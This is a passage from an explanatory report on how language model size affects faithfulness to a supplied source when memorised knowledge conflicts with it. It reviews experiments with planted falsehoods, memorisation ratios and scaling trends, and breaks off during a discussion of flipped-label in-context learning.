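# Model size and faithfulness to a source: when memorised knowledge competes with the text provided

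## Memorised knowledge, supplied text and what faithfulness means

In research on language models, faithfulness is the agreement of a model's output with the text or data it was given. It matters whenever the output should be based on that material, as when a model summarises a medical record, answers a question from a contract or puts a row of a table into words. A model also memorises many facts in training, and these do not always match the material supplied. Larger models memorise more facts, and researchers disagree about whether they therefore follow a supplied text less closely or, because they are better at reading, more closely.

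### Two places a fact can come from

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text, given the words before it. Those probabilities depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In this report, a model's size means its number of parameters, which ranges from tens of millions to more than a trillion. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the words that actually came next more probable. The result is called a base model. Any later training is called post-training, which includes instruction tuning (practice on examples of requests and good responses) and reinforcement learning (rewards for outputs that people or programs score highly).

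One kind of later training, fine-tuning on pairs, bears directly on faithfulness. Each pair joins a source, such as a table, to a target, the reference output that the model should learn to produce, such as a sentence that a person wrote about the table. Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*, study models trained in this way to turn tables and similar records into prose. If s is the source and w₁, w₂, … wₙ are the words of an output, the model gives that output the probability

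p(w | s) = p(w₁ | s) × p(w₂ | w₁, s) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, s)

and fine-tuning shifts the parameters so that the target becomes more probable. Every word of the target counts as correct, including any word for which the source gives no ground.

A fact in the output can come from the source s or from the model's parameters, which the notation omits but which determine every probability in the formula. Facts stored in the parameters are the model's parametric knowledge. This knowledge is usually measured by asking questions without a source, and the share the model answers correctly is its closed-book recall. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models of many sizes 1,311 factual questions of graded obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, each tenfold increase in size was associated with about 16 more percentage points of correct answers.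 This leaves little doubt that larger models memorise more, but it doesn't show how they use that knowledge when a source is present.

Source and memory usually agree, so nobody can tell from the output which of them supplied the fact. Experimenters therefore alter the source. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage reports that the country declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The experimenters replace "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the passage and change nothing else. The passage now supports only the answer "Taiwan", which a careful reader who had never heard of the war would give. The model still answers "Germany", which must have come from its parameters because the word no longer appears in the passage.

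An alteration like this is a planted falsehood, and the clash it produces between the source and the model's memory is called a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists two other kinds of knowledge conflict: contradictions between supplied documents, and inconsistencies in a model's own memory, where rewording a question changes the answer. The dispute about model size concerns conflicts between source and memory.

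Such a conflict can arise only if the model has memorised something relevant to the question. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, illustrate this with a one-line source, "Harry hugged Voldemort", followed by a question about how friendly Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort are. Much training text describes the two as enemies, which would probably influence the answer. If the names are changed to Susie and Alia, the model has little to base its answer on except the hug.

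A correct source can also conflict with a model's memory when that memory is out of date. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, a passage that named Elon Musk as the chief executive of Twitter. When asked who held the post, the model answered Jack Dorsey, who had held it when the model's training text was written. One of the main reasons to give a model documents is to correct outdated memories, which fails if the model ignores the documents.

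### Faithfulness and factuality

The model that answers "Germany" to the Taiwan passage gives the historically correct answer, but not the one the passage supports. An answer is faithful if it agrees with the source, even if the source is false, and factual if it agrees with the world, even if the source doesn't mention the matter. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts this distinction and notes that some earlier work used "factuality" to mean agreement with the source, which makes the two words synonyms. People use the popular term "hallucination" for failures of either kind.

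The two standards cross to give four cases:

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The passage names Germany; the model answers "Germany" | The passage names Taiwan; the model answers "Taiwan" |
| **Unfaithful** | The passage names Taiwan; the model answers "Germany" | The passage names Taiwan; the model answers "Spain" |

Answers that are true but unfaithful to the source cause most of the trouble. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of test cases for summaries, gives a simple example. If a passage states that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is an error in a summary of that passage, even though the statement is true.

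An output can also be unfaithful without contradicting the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model's summary of a news article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the article did not give the year. Human judges examined summaries of 500 BBC articles and rated 26.9 per cent of the best system's summaries faithful and another 7.8 per cent unfaithful but factual. Most of what the systems added was wrong. Those models were small by present standards, however, and a model with better closed-book recall has more true information to add.

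In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) turn the distinction into two rules for marking an answer as faulty. The faithfulness rule marks an answer as faulty if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. The factual-correctness rule does so only if the reference text contradicts a claim, or if a specific claim (a name, a date, a number) is untrue. Suppose the unaltered passage mentions only Germany and the model answers "Germany and Austria-Hungary". The United States did declare war on Austria-Hungary, in December 1917, so the answer is faulty under the faithfulness rule but not under the factual-correctness rule.

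The factual-correctness rule assumes the reference is right. It would mark "Germany" as an error because the Taiwan passage contradicts it. Anyone working with planted falsehoods has to check answers against real-world facts instead.

Whether a true addition is a fault depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues accept factual additions that improve a summary, and they report that the field has no consensus on this. A lawyer who wants to know what a contract says would presumably be stricter.

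### The memorisation ratio

Experiments with planted falsehoods need a number that sums up which way a model leans, and the common choice is the memorisation ratio, which also comes from Longpre and colleagues:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that match the original, memorised fact, and p_s is the share that match the substitute planted in the source. M is 0 for a model that always follows the source and 1 for a model that always repeats the memorised fact.

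In an invented test of 100 altered passages, a model gives the memorised answer 24 times, the planted answer 56 times and something else 20 times. Then M = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.30. M can mislead because it leaves out the 20 other answers. A second model that gives the memorised answer 6 times, the planted answer 14 times and something else 80 times also has M = 0.30, though it follows the source in only 14 cases out of 100. If the first model still gave 24 memorised answers but only 36 planted ones, M would rise to 0.40 because the model read the passages less accurately, even though it answered from memory no more often. Judging how faithful a model is therefore requires p_s as well as M.

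A model cannot answer from memory if it never learned the fact, so experimenters first discard questions that the model gets wrong. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly from the unaltered passage, whereas Zhou and colleagues kept those it answered correctly with no passage. Only the second filter directly establishes that the model had memorised the fact.

### Noisy targets

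The unsupported facts discussed so far come from pretraining. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to add unsupported facts through noisy targets, which are training examples whose reference output contains statements the source does not support.

Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, give an example from WikiBio, a dataset that pairs tables of biographical facts with descriptions of the same people. One table lists Michael Dahlquist's name, his birth in Seattle in 1965, his death in 2005 and his occupation, drummer. The reference sentence adds that he played in the band Silkworm, which is true but not in the table. A model trained on this pair is rewarded for producing "Silkworm" anyway, and over many such pairs it can learn that a good description goes beyond the table. Dhingra and colleagues found extra information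 in 62 per cent of WikiBio's references.

The general name for the gap between a source and its reference output is source-reference divergence. Fillippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, offers a simple way to measure it, as the share of the distinct words in the target that do not occur in the source:

divergence = 1 − (words in both target and source) / (words in target)

Ten of the 16 distinct words and numbers in the Dahlquist sentence appear in the table, so the sentence scores 1 − 10/16, or 0.375. Four of the six missing words are "was", "a", "in" and "the". The measure is therefore crude, and makes more sense for ranking examples within a dataset than for judging a single sentence.

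Noise of this sort is hard to avoid because, as Mahapatra and Garain explain, dataset builders often take sources and references from different places, and human annotators add things they happen to know. It also occurs in summarisation data. Maynez and colleagues used the introductory sentences that journalists wrote for BBC articles as reference summaries, and the judges found that 76.9 per cent of them contained material the article did not support.

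### Why size is hard to isolate

Isolating the effect of size requires keeping everything else constant. Comparing models within a family comes closest to this. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built and trained in nearly the same way. The *Pythia* (2023) family was made for such comparisons, and its models share an architecture and were trained on the same data in the same order. Du and colleagues used six Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

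Comparisons across model families are much weaker evidence about the effect of size than comparisons within a family. Mahapatra and Garain tested twelve models from five families. They fine-tuned all the parameters of the small T5 and BART models. To save memory, they stored the parameters of the larger OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2 models at reduced precision and trained only a small added set. A gap in faithfulness between T5 and Llama 2 could reflect that difference, the pretraining data or the network design. A gap between the OPT models of 2.7 and 13 billion parameters is easier to attribute to size.

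Model families also cover a limited range of sizes. The largest Pythia model is more than a hundred times smaller than the largest open-weight models, and a trend among small models may not continue in larger ones.

The problem is worse for the leading commercial models, because their developers do not publish parameter counts. Li estimates the counts from factual recall, but only to within a factor of about three either way. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Refusals distort the estimates further. Anthropic's Claude Opus appears to shrink from 892 billion parameters in version 4.5 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes to later versions declining to answer more often. A more serious problem for the present question is that these estimates infer size from memory, so they cannot serve as independent evidence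 about how the two interact.

Even a model's exact parameter count would not show how it was trained. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models. The companies averaged about 41 out of 100, and training data and computing power were among the subjects they disclosed least about. When a large commercial model is more faithful than a small one, an outsider cannot tell how much of the difference comes from its size and how much from post-training that rewarded close reading.

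There are three competing views of how model size affects faithfulness. The first is that larger models drift further from the source because they have memorised more facts that can conflict with it. Mahapatra and Garain report results in this direction for data-to-text generation. The second is that larger models are more faithful because they read better and, as Zhou and colleagues found, are more likely to replace a memorised answer with the one in the source when the two differ. The third, which Filippova argues for, is that unfaithfulness comes mainly from noisy training data, which teaches a model to write things its source does not support.

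## The case that larger models hold on to what they memorised

The view that larger models drift further from their sources rests on three premises:

1. A larger model stores more facts.
2. A larger model stores each fact more firmly, so a text that contradicts the fact changes its answer less.
3. When the source and a memorised fact disagree, the model gives the answer that has the stronger support inside the network.

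These premises don't quite establish that a larger model will answer from memory more often when its memory and the source disagree. They give a reason to expect support for the memorised answer to grow with model size, but a larger model presumably also reads better, which strengthens support for the source's answer. The model answers from memory when the memorised answer has more support, so the conclusion holds only if that support grows faster with size than support for the source's answer. Only experiments can settle whether it does.

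### Support for the premises

Li's closed-book tests already support the first premise, and Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, give the relationship a precise form. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from broad fields to subjects with fewer than 50 publications, and checked the references against bibliographic databases. For 16 of the models, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the formula

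quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

describes how accurate the references were. P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for how much training text covers it. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Near the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in size adds 0.22 to 0.24 to the quality score in three of the four model families. Size and topic coverage together account for 60 per cent of the variation.

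Smith and colleagues suggest that the cause is interference between facts, which overlap because a network has more facts to store than separate directions to store them in. On this account, extra parameters reduce the interference, and extra training text about a fact strengthens its signal. They offer this explanation to motivate the formula, not as a proven mechanism. If it is right, it is also a reason to think that larger models store facts more firmly, because the same fact would stand out more clearly from the interference.

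Du and colleagues tested more directly how firmly models hold on to memorised knowledge. They took 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language, and collected 50 real entities and 50 invented ones for each. They put short statements about these entities in front of a question. Their susceptibility score measures how far such statements shift a model's uncertainty about the answer. When the question was open-ended, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters had significantly lower susceptibility for real entities than for invented ones in 73 of the 122 kinds. The gap was absent in the 70-million-parameter model and generally widened with size.

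Du and colleagues take this to mean that larger models have stronger prior knowledge of the real entities. That is the natural reading, but the gap would also widen if larger models became more responsive to statements about unfamiliar names and no less responsive to statements about familiar ones.

*ClashEval* (2024) offers the best direct evidence for the premise that the stronger signal wins. It compares how probable a model's answer was without a document with how often the model switched to a different answer given in a document. Across six sets of questions, the more probable the model's first answer, the less often it switched. The fitted slopes ran from −0.1 to −0.45, so a model that went from no confidence in its own answer to complete confidence would adopt the document's answer 10 to 45 percentage points less often. The effect was stronger for questions about dates than for questions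 about the news. Where the slope was only −0.1, most of the behaviour had other causes.

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) make the same argument in *Inverse Scaling*, using results from a public contest for tasks on which models do worse as they grow. They received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. In four of the winning tasks, the prompt conflicts with something familiar from pretraining. One requires the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Another requires it to finish a phrase that opens like a famous quotation but ends differently. The Redefine task sets π to 462 and poses questions that depend on the new value. People find these tasks easy, and small models usually copied the misspelt word, but larger models failed more often.

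McKenzie and colleagues conclude that larger models seem to rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. By "larger" they mean trained with more computation, which can come from more data as well as more parameters. On several of the prize-winning tasks, performance declined among small and medium models but recovered in the largest, so the earlier decline did not predict how the largest models would perform.

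### T5 models fine-tuned to answer questions

Longpre and colleagues ran an early experiment on model size and planted falsehoods, using T5, a Google model family, at 60 million, 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on Natural Questions, a collection of real questions that people had asked, and gave it one passage per question from an automatic search system. At test time, they instead gave the model the correct passage with the answer swapped for another of the same type, such as one person for another or one date for another.

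The test used four groups of questions: questions from the fine-tuning set, new questions whose answers appeared in that set, new questions whose answers did not, and questions from a separate collection about news stories.

The memorisation ratio rose with model size in every group. For the fine-tuning questions and the new questions with familiar answers, it rose from below 15 per cent in the smallest model to at least 50 per cent in the largest, with no sign of levelling off. Longpre and colleagues found it most striking that the ratio also rose among the largest models for questions with unfamiliar answers.

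This is the clearest size trend in the early literature, but most of what the models repeated came from fine-tuning. In the main version of the experiment, the ratio was 29.5 per cent on the fine-tuning questions, 27.1 per cent on new questions with familiar answers and only 1.5 per cent on new questions with unfamiliar answers. A larger network can memorise more of its fine-tuning set, which is somewhat different from relying on a fact it learned in pretraining.

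How much a model relies on memory also depends on the passages used in fine-tuning. The search system sometimes returned a passage that did not contain the answer, and because the model still had to give the right answer, it learned to answer without the passage. Longpre and colleagues found that the memorisation ratio rose as the quality of the retrieved passages fell, and that training on passages that always contained the answer brought it close to zero. Their size comparison used only retrieved passages, so it shows that larger T5 models learned to ignore passages more thoroughly when some lacked the answer, but not that they would have done so if every passage had contained it.

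The swaps also damaged some passages. Human graders picked out the planted answer in the altered passages 82 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the correct answer in the originals. But all four models received passages with the same kind of damage, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them.

### World capitals

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested base models without fine-tuning them. They gave the models a single false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. In this example, they counted Warsaw as memorised and London as taken from the source. They paired every country with every other country's capital to produce 62,992 prompts. They tested OpenAI's early GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

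Larger models gave the memorised capital more often. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters named it in 43 per cent of cases and the false capital in 26 per cent, a memorisation ratio of 0.62. The change came first for countries that appear often in the training text and spread to rarer ones as the models grew. This fits the argument well, since a network should firmly store frequent facts first.

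The familiarity of the planted answer also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. Yu and colleagues found that models adopted an obscure capital such as Palikir more readily than a famous one such as Beijing. Longpre and colleagues had found the opposite for people's names on questions close to the fine-tuning data, where the model adopted more popular substitutes more often. Perhaps Beijing is a special case because the model associates it so strongly with China, but neither experiment tests this.

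In September 2026 *Memory vs. Context?* repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. It also added five other kinds of fact. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the share of memorised answers. A correlation of +1 would mean that the share always rises with size, and 0 would mean that it has no overall tendency to rise or fall.

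| Kind of fact | Memorised answers, average over 31 models | Rank correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 30% | +0.48 |
| Official language | 58% | +0.43 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | +0.80 |
| Author of a book | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 7% | +0.77 |
| Company founder | 7% | +0.81 |
| All together | 24% | +0.53 |

Every correlation is positive, so the trend Yu and colleagues saw was not limited to capitals. However, the correlations are highest for facts that models seldom gave from memory, and some of the rise with model size may only mean that the small models had never learned who wrote the book or founded the company.

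The pooled figure also mixes families that behave differently. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, the correlation was +0.85 among the Qwen3 base models and +0.50 in Pythia, although for company headquarters it was −0.56 in Pythia. In GPT-2 the average was +0.20 over only three kinds of fact, because no GPT-2 model ever gave the memorised answer on the other three. Each version of Ministral-3 comes in only three sizes, too few for a rank correlation to be very informative.

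Even where the correlation is high, growth need not be steady. Averaging the results that *Memory vs. Context?* gives for ten groups of countries yields the following shares of memorised capitals in Pythia:

| Parameters | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised capital | 3% | 10% | 15% | 39% | 64% | 34% | 44% |

The original study tested models only up to 2.8 billion parameters, the size that turns out to give the memorised capital most often. From those results alone, a reader would have expected the 12-billion-parameter model to give it nearly every time.

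Seventeen of the 31 models showed the link with how common a country is, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), against 300 billion for Pythia, so it may have memorised even the rare countries firmly. The measure of how common a country is could also be a poor guide to how often the country appears in Qwen3's training text, which Alibaba has not released.

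### Post-training and the wording of the question

Post-training affects these results more than size does. *Memory vs. Context?* compares post-trained models with base models of the same size. Post-training lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in the Reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version. The effect varies much more in individual comparisons. On book authorship, post-training lowered the share by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 61.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct model.

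These figures probably misrepresent how post-trained models behave in ordinary use. All 31 models received the prompt as plain text to continue, without the chat format normally used in post-training, and were limited to ten tokens, which left reasoning models no room to reason. Using the same setup for every model makes the comparison fairer but the test less realistic.

The wording of the question had an even larger effect. The researchers kept the false sentence the same and tried five ways of asking for the capital. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when asked the plain question, but gave it 95.0 per cent of the time when the prompt continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2.1 to 95.2 per cent. The largest swing reported in the abstract is 80 percentage points, which matches the paper's earlier test on Pythia alone, but the swing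 reaches 95 points in the test on all 31 models.

In Pythia, the swing grew with model size, from 22.6 points at 160 million parameters to 89.8 points at 12 billion. "Of course" implies that the answer is common knowledge, and larger models may be better at picking up that hint. Whatever the reason, Qwen3-14B would look perfectly faithful to its source under one wording and almost entirely unresponsive to it under another, so it is hard to attribute a fixed preference for memory to such a model.

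A single false sentence is also a very thin source. When the researchers replaced it with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same falsehood, all 31 models gave the source's answer more often. The change was greatest where memory had been strongest, as these figures for the Qwen3 base models show:

| Qwen3 base model | Answers from the source, one sentence | Answers from the source, full passage |
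|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 89% | 95% |
| 1.7B | 77% | 96% |
| 4B | 61% | 95% |
| 8B | 39% | 97% |
| 14B | 40% | 96% |

The larger models look much less faithful than the smaller ones when given one sentence, but the size trend disappears when they are given a paragraph. Pythia behaved similarly above 160 million parameters, with every model following the source 92 to 94 per cent of the time. Ministral-3 Instruct was the exception, following the source only 71 to 76 per cent of the time even with the full passage. The disappearance of the trend is probably the paper's most damaging result for the argument from memorisation, because people who give a model a document usually give it more than one sentence.

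Repetition worked almost as well. Stating the false capital twice brought source-following to between 85 and 97 per cent in every Pythia model. Unrelated text had less predictable effects. Adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised source-following from 29 to 93 per cent in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but lowered it by 38.8 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model.

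A further test casts doubt on the small models' apparent faithfulness. The researchers changed the sentence to a denial, "The capital of Poland is not London", and compared the probabilities the models gave to Warsaw and London as answers. The smallest Pythia model favoured London in 96 per cent of cases when the sentence asserted it and in 97 per cent when the sentence denied it. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 51 per cent to 9 per cent. The small model was repeating a city that had just appeared, regardless of the sentence's meaning, and such repetition counts as faithfulness in a test with planted falsehoods.

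### False statements and random words

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, separate the copying of words from the effect of what a text means. Before a model turns its predictions into probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, the logit. Kukreja and colleagues measured how much a piece of text in front of a question raises the score of a word in that text:

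Δ = score with the text − score without the text

For the question of Germany's capital, the text could be a false statement ("The capital of Germany is Munich"), a true statement about something related ("The capital of France is Paris"), a true but irrelevant statement ("Dolphins are mammals") or a random word ("Telescope"). The experiment ran about 4.3 million such prompts, covering 47 kinds of fact, through seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters.

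In each condition the effect followed a power law, E(N) = a × Nᵇ, where N is the number of parameters and a and b are constants that they fitted to the measurements. For false statements the exponent b was −0.33. Doubling a model's size therefore multiplies the effect by 2^−0.33, or about 0.80, a cut of a fifth. The step from 111 million to 13 billion parameters is a factor of about 117, so the law predicts

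9.69 × 117^−0.33 ≈ 9.69 × 0.208 ≈ 2.0

for the largest model, given the 9.69 measured in the smallest. The measured value was 2.30. The table does the same calculation for the other sizes and adds the measurements for random words.

| Parameters | False statement, measured | False statement, predicted from the smallest model | Random word, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 9.69 | – | 0.82 |
| 256M | 7.99 | 7.4 | 0.89 |
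| 590M | 6.50 | 5.6 | 0.87 |
| 1.3B | 4.54 | 4.3 | 1.28 |
| 2.7B | 2.46 | 3.4 | 1.76 |
| 6.7B | 2.77 | 2.5 | 1.93 |
| 13B | 2.30 | 2.0 | 1.97 |

The law captures the overall fall but not its shape. Nearly all of the decline happens below 2.7 billion parameters, and the last three values barely differ. Extending the curve to hundreds of billions of parameters would be risky. The fit is better in Pythia, where the exponent was −0.258 and the effect fell from 4.85 at 410 million parameters to 2.06 at 12 billion. The same calculation predicts 2.03 at 12 billion.

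Δ tracks only the false answer, so it doesn't show which answer is ahead. When the false statement was present, the smallest Cerebras-GPT model scored the false answer 5.53 higher than the true one on average, or odds of about 250 to 1. The largest was the only one of the seven models to score the true answer higher, by an average of 1.03, or odds of nearly 3 to 1. This is the result to expect if larger models hold on to what they memorised, and the comparison stays within one model family.

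Random words, by contrast, had a larger effect on larger models. Putting "Telescope" before the question about Germany's capital raises that word's score as an answer, even though it gives no reason to choose it. The increase more than doubled between the smallest model and the largest, with an exponent of +0.217. The effect of irrelevant true statements also grew with model size, with an exponent of +0.091.

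Kukreja and colleagues explain the contrast by two tendencies that both strengthen with size. One is to repeat words that appeared recently, whatever they mean. The other is to hold back information that clashes with stored knowledge or doesn't fit the question. A random word makes no claim, so only the first tendency applies. Both apply to a false statement, but the second is stronger. The explanation fits the results, but they measured only the models' scores and did not look for the two tendencies inside the network.

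If it is right, only particular kinds of supplied text have less effect on larger models, and memory may not be the whole reason. The related true statement "The capital of France is Paris" doesn't contradict anything the model knows about Germany, yet the amount by which it raised the score of "Paris" as Germany's capital also fell with size, from 7.06 to 3.90. A model that understands that the sentence is about France has good reason to ignore it, so at least some of the decline reflects better reading.

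The models were also not told to answer from the text, and Kukreja and colleagues describe the falling effect of false statements as resistance to misinformation, a strength. In a system whose users expect answers from a document, the same behaviour would be a failure of faithfulness.

### When the source passes through a compressor

*When Less is More* (2026) examines a different arrangement, context compression. Long documents take a lot of computation to process, so some systems use one model, the compressor, to turn a document into a short series of vectors (lists of numbers), which the paper calls memory tokens. A second model, the decoder, receives these vectors instead of the document. The researchers trained compressors from two families, Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 to 90 billion), and paired them all with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama decoder. They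 used three compression rates, the highest of which, 64×, turns a 640-token passage into ten vectors.

The training rewarded the decoder for rebuilding the original passage word for word. To test for interference from memory, the researchers compressed passages with planted falsehoods, such as the statement that Einstein was born in France, and asked about the altered fact. They also computed BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many short runs of words the rebuilt passage shares with the original. The results for the Llama compressors were:

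| Compressor | BLEU at 4× | Answers that match the source at 4× | BLEU at 64× | Answers that match the source at 64× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 3B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 11B | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 90B | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

The 90-billion-parameter compressor produced the best reconstructions by BLEU and the worst or joint worst answers. A reconstruction can score well on BLEU and still lead to a wrong answer, because changing "France" to "Germany" barely lowers the score. Qwen3 showed a similar pattern. At 64×, its best score was 0.62, with the 4-billion-parameter compressor, and the smallest and largest compressors both scored 0.52.

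Compressors of about 3 to 4 billion parameters had the best score, or tied for it, at every rate. At 4×, though, they beat smaller ones by at most a hundredth of a point, and scores differed mainly because the largest compressors did worse. The mid-sized compressors were also not always best on practical tasks. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, scores fell steadily from 24.1 out of 100 with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 compressor to 14.6 with the 32-billion-parameter one. The score was 33.3 with the uncompressed text and 9.1 with no text.

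The researchers considered whether the decoder was too weak to use what a large compressor produced, so they tried decoders of other sizes. The 32-billion-parameter compressor still did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one on the questions about altered facts and relations, even when paired with a 32-billion-parameter decoder.

The worse answers from the largest compressors don't by themselves confirm the argument, because the task differs from ordinary reading. A model that has the document in its prompt keeps a separate internal representation of every token, so each time it writes a word it can go back to the place where "France" appears in the source and copy it. A decoder that receives ten vectors in place of 640 tokens can't do this. If the vectors leave the country uncertain, the sensible guess is the one usually associated with Einstein. The task therefore requires some reliance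 on memorised knowledge, more than a model needs when it can reread its source.

Memorised facts cannot account for all of the damage. The study also tested whether the compressed passage preserved who did what to whom, as in "Alice hit Bob", where no memorised fact favours either order. Larger compressors did worse there too. At 64× compression, accuracy was 0.41 with the 3-billion-parameter Llama compressor and 0.28 with the 90-billion-parameter one. *When Less is More* traces this to the vectors. With larger compressors, the decoder was less certain which word of the passage came next, so several plausible versions of the passage remained open. This loss of precision would produce errors even in a system that had memorised nothing about the subject.

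### A benchmark where the trend reverses

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, tested twelve models from four families, with about half a billion to 70 billion parameters. They altered facts from the public database Wikidata and had a language model write supporting texts in the style of an encyclopaedia, a book or a news report. The questions were multiple choice, and for each model they kept only those it answered correctly both with and without a supporting text, so that it had really memorised the answers.

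All twelve models had memorisation ratios below 50 per cent when the altered text was the only text supplied. This agrees with the results for coherent passages in *Memory vs. Context?*, whereas models often failed when given single false sentences.

Su and colleagues instead gave the model two texts, one that supported the memorised answer and one that contradicted it. Contrary to the argument from memorisation, the larger models within each family had lower memorisation ratios. In Llama 2, the average ratio fell by 5.12 percentage points from 7 to 13 billion parameters and by a further 6.37 from 13 to 70 billion.

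The ratio is harder to interpret because one of the two texts supports the memorised answer, so a model that gives this answer may be drawing on the text rather than on memory. The order of the texts also mattered. When the contradicting text came last, the ratio was 56.44 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 38.97 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter one, so part of the trend may be a tendency, increasing with size, to favour the last text. Still, even with a text supporting the memorised answer, the larger models abandoned it more readily than the smaller ones did.

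## The case that larger models follow their sources better

People who expect larger models to be more faithful point to common errors, such as attaching a date to the wrong event, overlooking an exception several pages into a contract or ignoring an instruction to use only the text. These are failures to read accurately or follow instructions, and larger models do both better. Proponents think memorised knowledge matters less because most of the documents people give to models are true, and a model that has memorised more true facts should disagree with a true document less often.

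The experiments with single false sentences suggest that a larger model stores each fact more firmly. Larger models could still follow their sources better overall if their better reading helps more than their firmer memories hurt. That balance depends on how often source and memory conflict.

### How the errors add up

Let c be the share of questions on which the source contradicts something the model has memorised, h the share of those conflicts in which the model keeps to its memory, and m the share of all answers that are wrong because the model misread the source. If no answer contains both kinds of error, the total drift from the source is

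D = c × h + m

When the source is true, it conflicts with the model's memory only if the model has memorised a wrong answer. The table gives an invented example in which the large model has memorised twice as many answers as the small one, gets fewer of them wrong, and keeps to them twice as often when they conflict with the source.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a memorised answer | 40% | 80% |
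| Share of those answers that are wrong | 30% | 10% |
| Rate of conflict with a true source, c | 12% | 8% |
| Rate of keeping to memory in a conflict, h | 20% | 40% |
| Misreading, m | 15% | 4% |
| **Drift from a true source** | 2.4% + 15% = **17.4%** | 3.2% + 4% = **7.2%** |
| **Drift when every source holds a planted falsehood (c = 100%)** | 20% + 15% = **35%** | 40% + 4% = **44%** |

Memory causes slightly more errors in the large model than in the small one, but overall the large model strays from a true source less than half as much. When every source contradicts the model's memory, the large model strays more, even though the models are the same. If both models faced the same rate of conflict, the large one would stray more only when sources contradicted its memory on more than 55 per cent of the questions. Few real collections of documents would contradict a model that often.

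The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a better-informed model has fewer conflicts between its memory and the source. Conflicts become rarer with size only if the share of memories that are wrong shrinks faster than the number of memories grows. In the example, the number doubles while the share that is wrong falls by two thirds, so conflicts become rarer. This might not hold for documents about recent events, because larger models are more likely to have memorised the facts that have since gone out of date. No model has memorised much about a private contract, so nearly all departures from its text are misreadings.

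### Following flipped labels

The two views disagree most directly about whether larger models give up memorised answers more readily. Zhou and colleagues found that they do, and so did Su and colleagues when they supplied two opposing texts. A better-known result comes from *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They studied in-context learning, where the model has to infer a task from worked examples in the prompt, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative".

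The experimenters flipped the labels, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative", and then asked the model to label a new review. They used six two-label tasks, gave 16 examples of each label, and marked the answers against the original labels. A model that ignores the flipped examples therefore keeps its usual accuracy, one that guesses scores 50 per cent, and one that follows the examples perfectly scores close to zero.

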